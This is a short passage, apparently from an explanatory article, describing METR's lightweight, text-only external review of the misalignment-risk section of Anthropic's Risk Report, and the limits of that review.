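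Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report's text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Reviewing the text can reveal gaps in the reasoning, but not whether a second team with access to the models would have found the same things inside them. METR expects different terms for future reviews.
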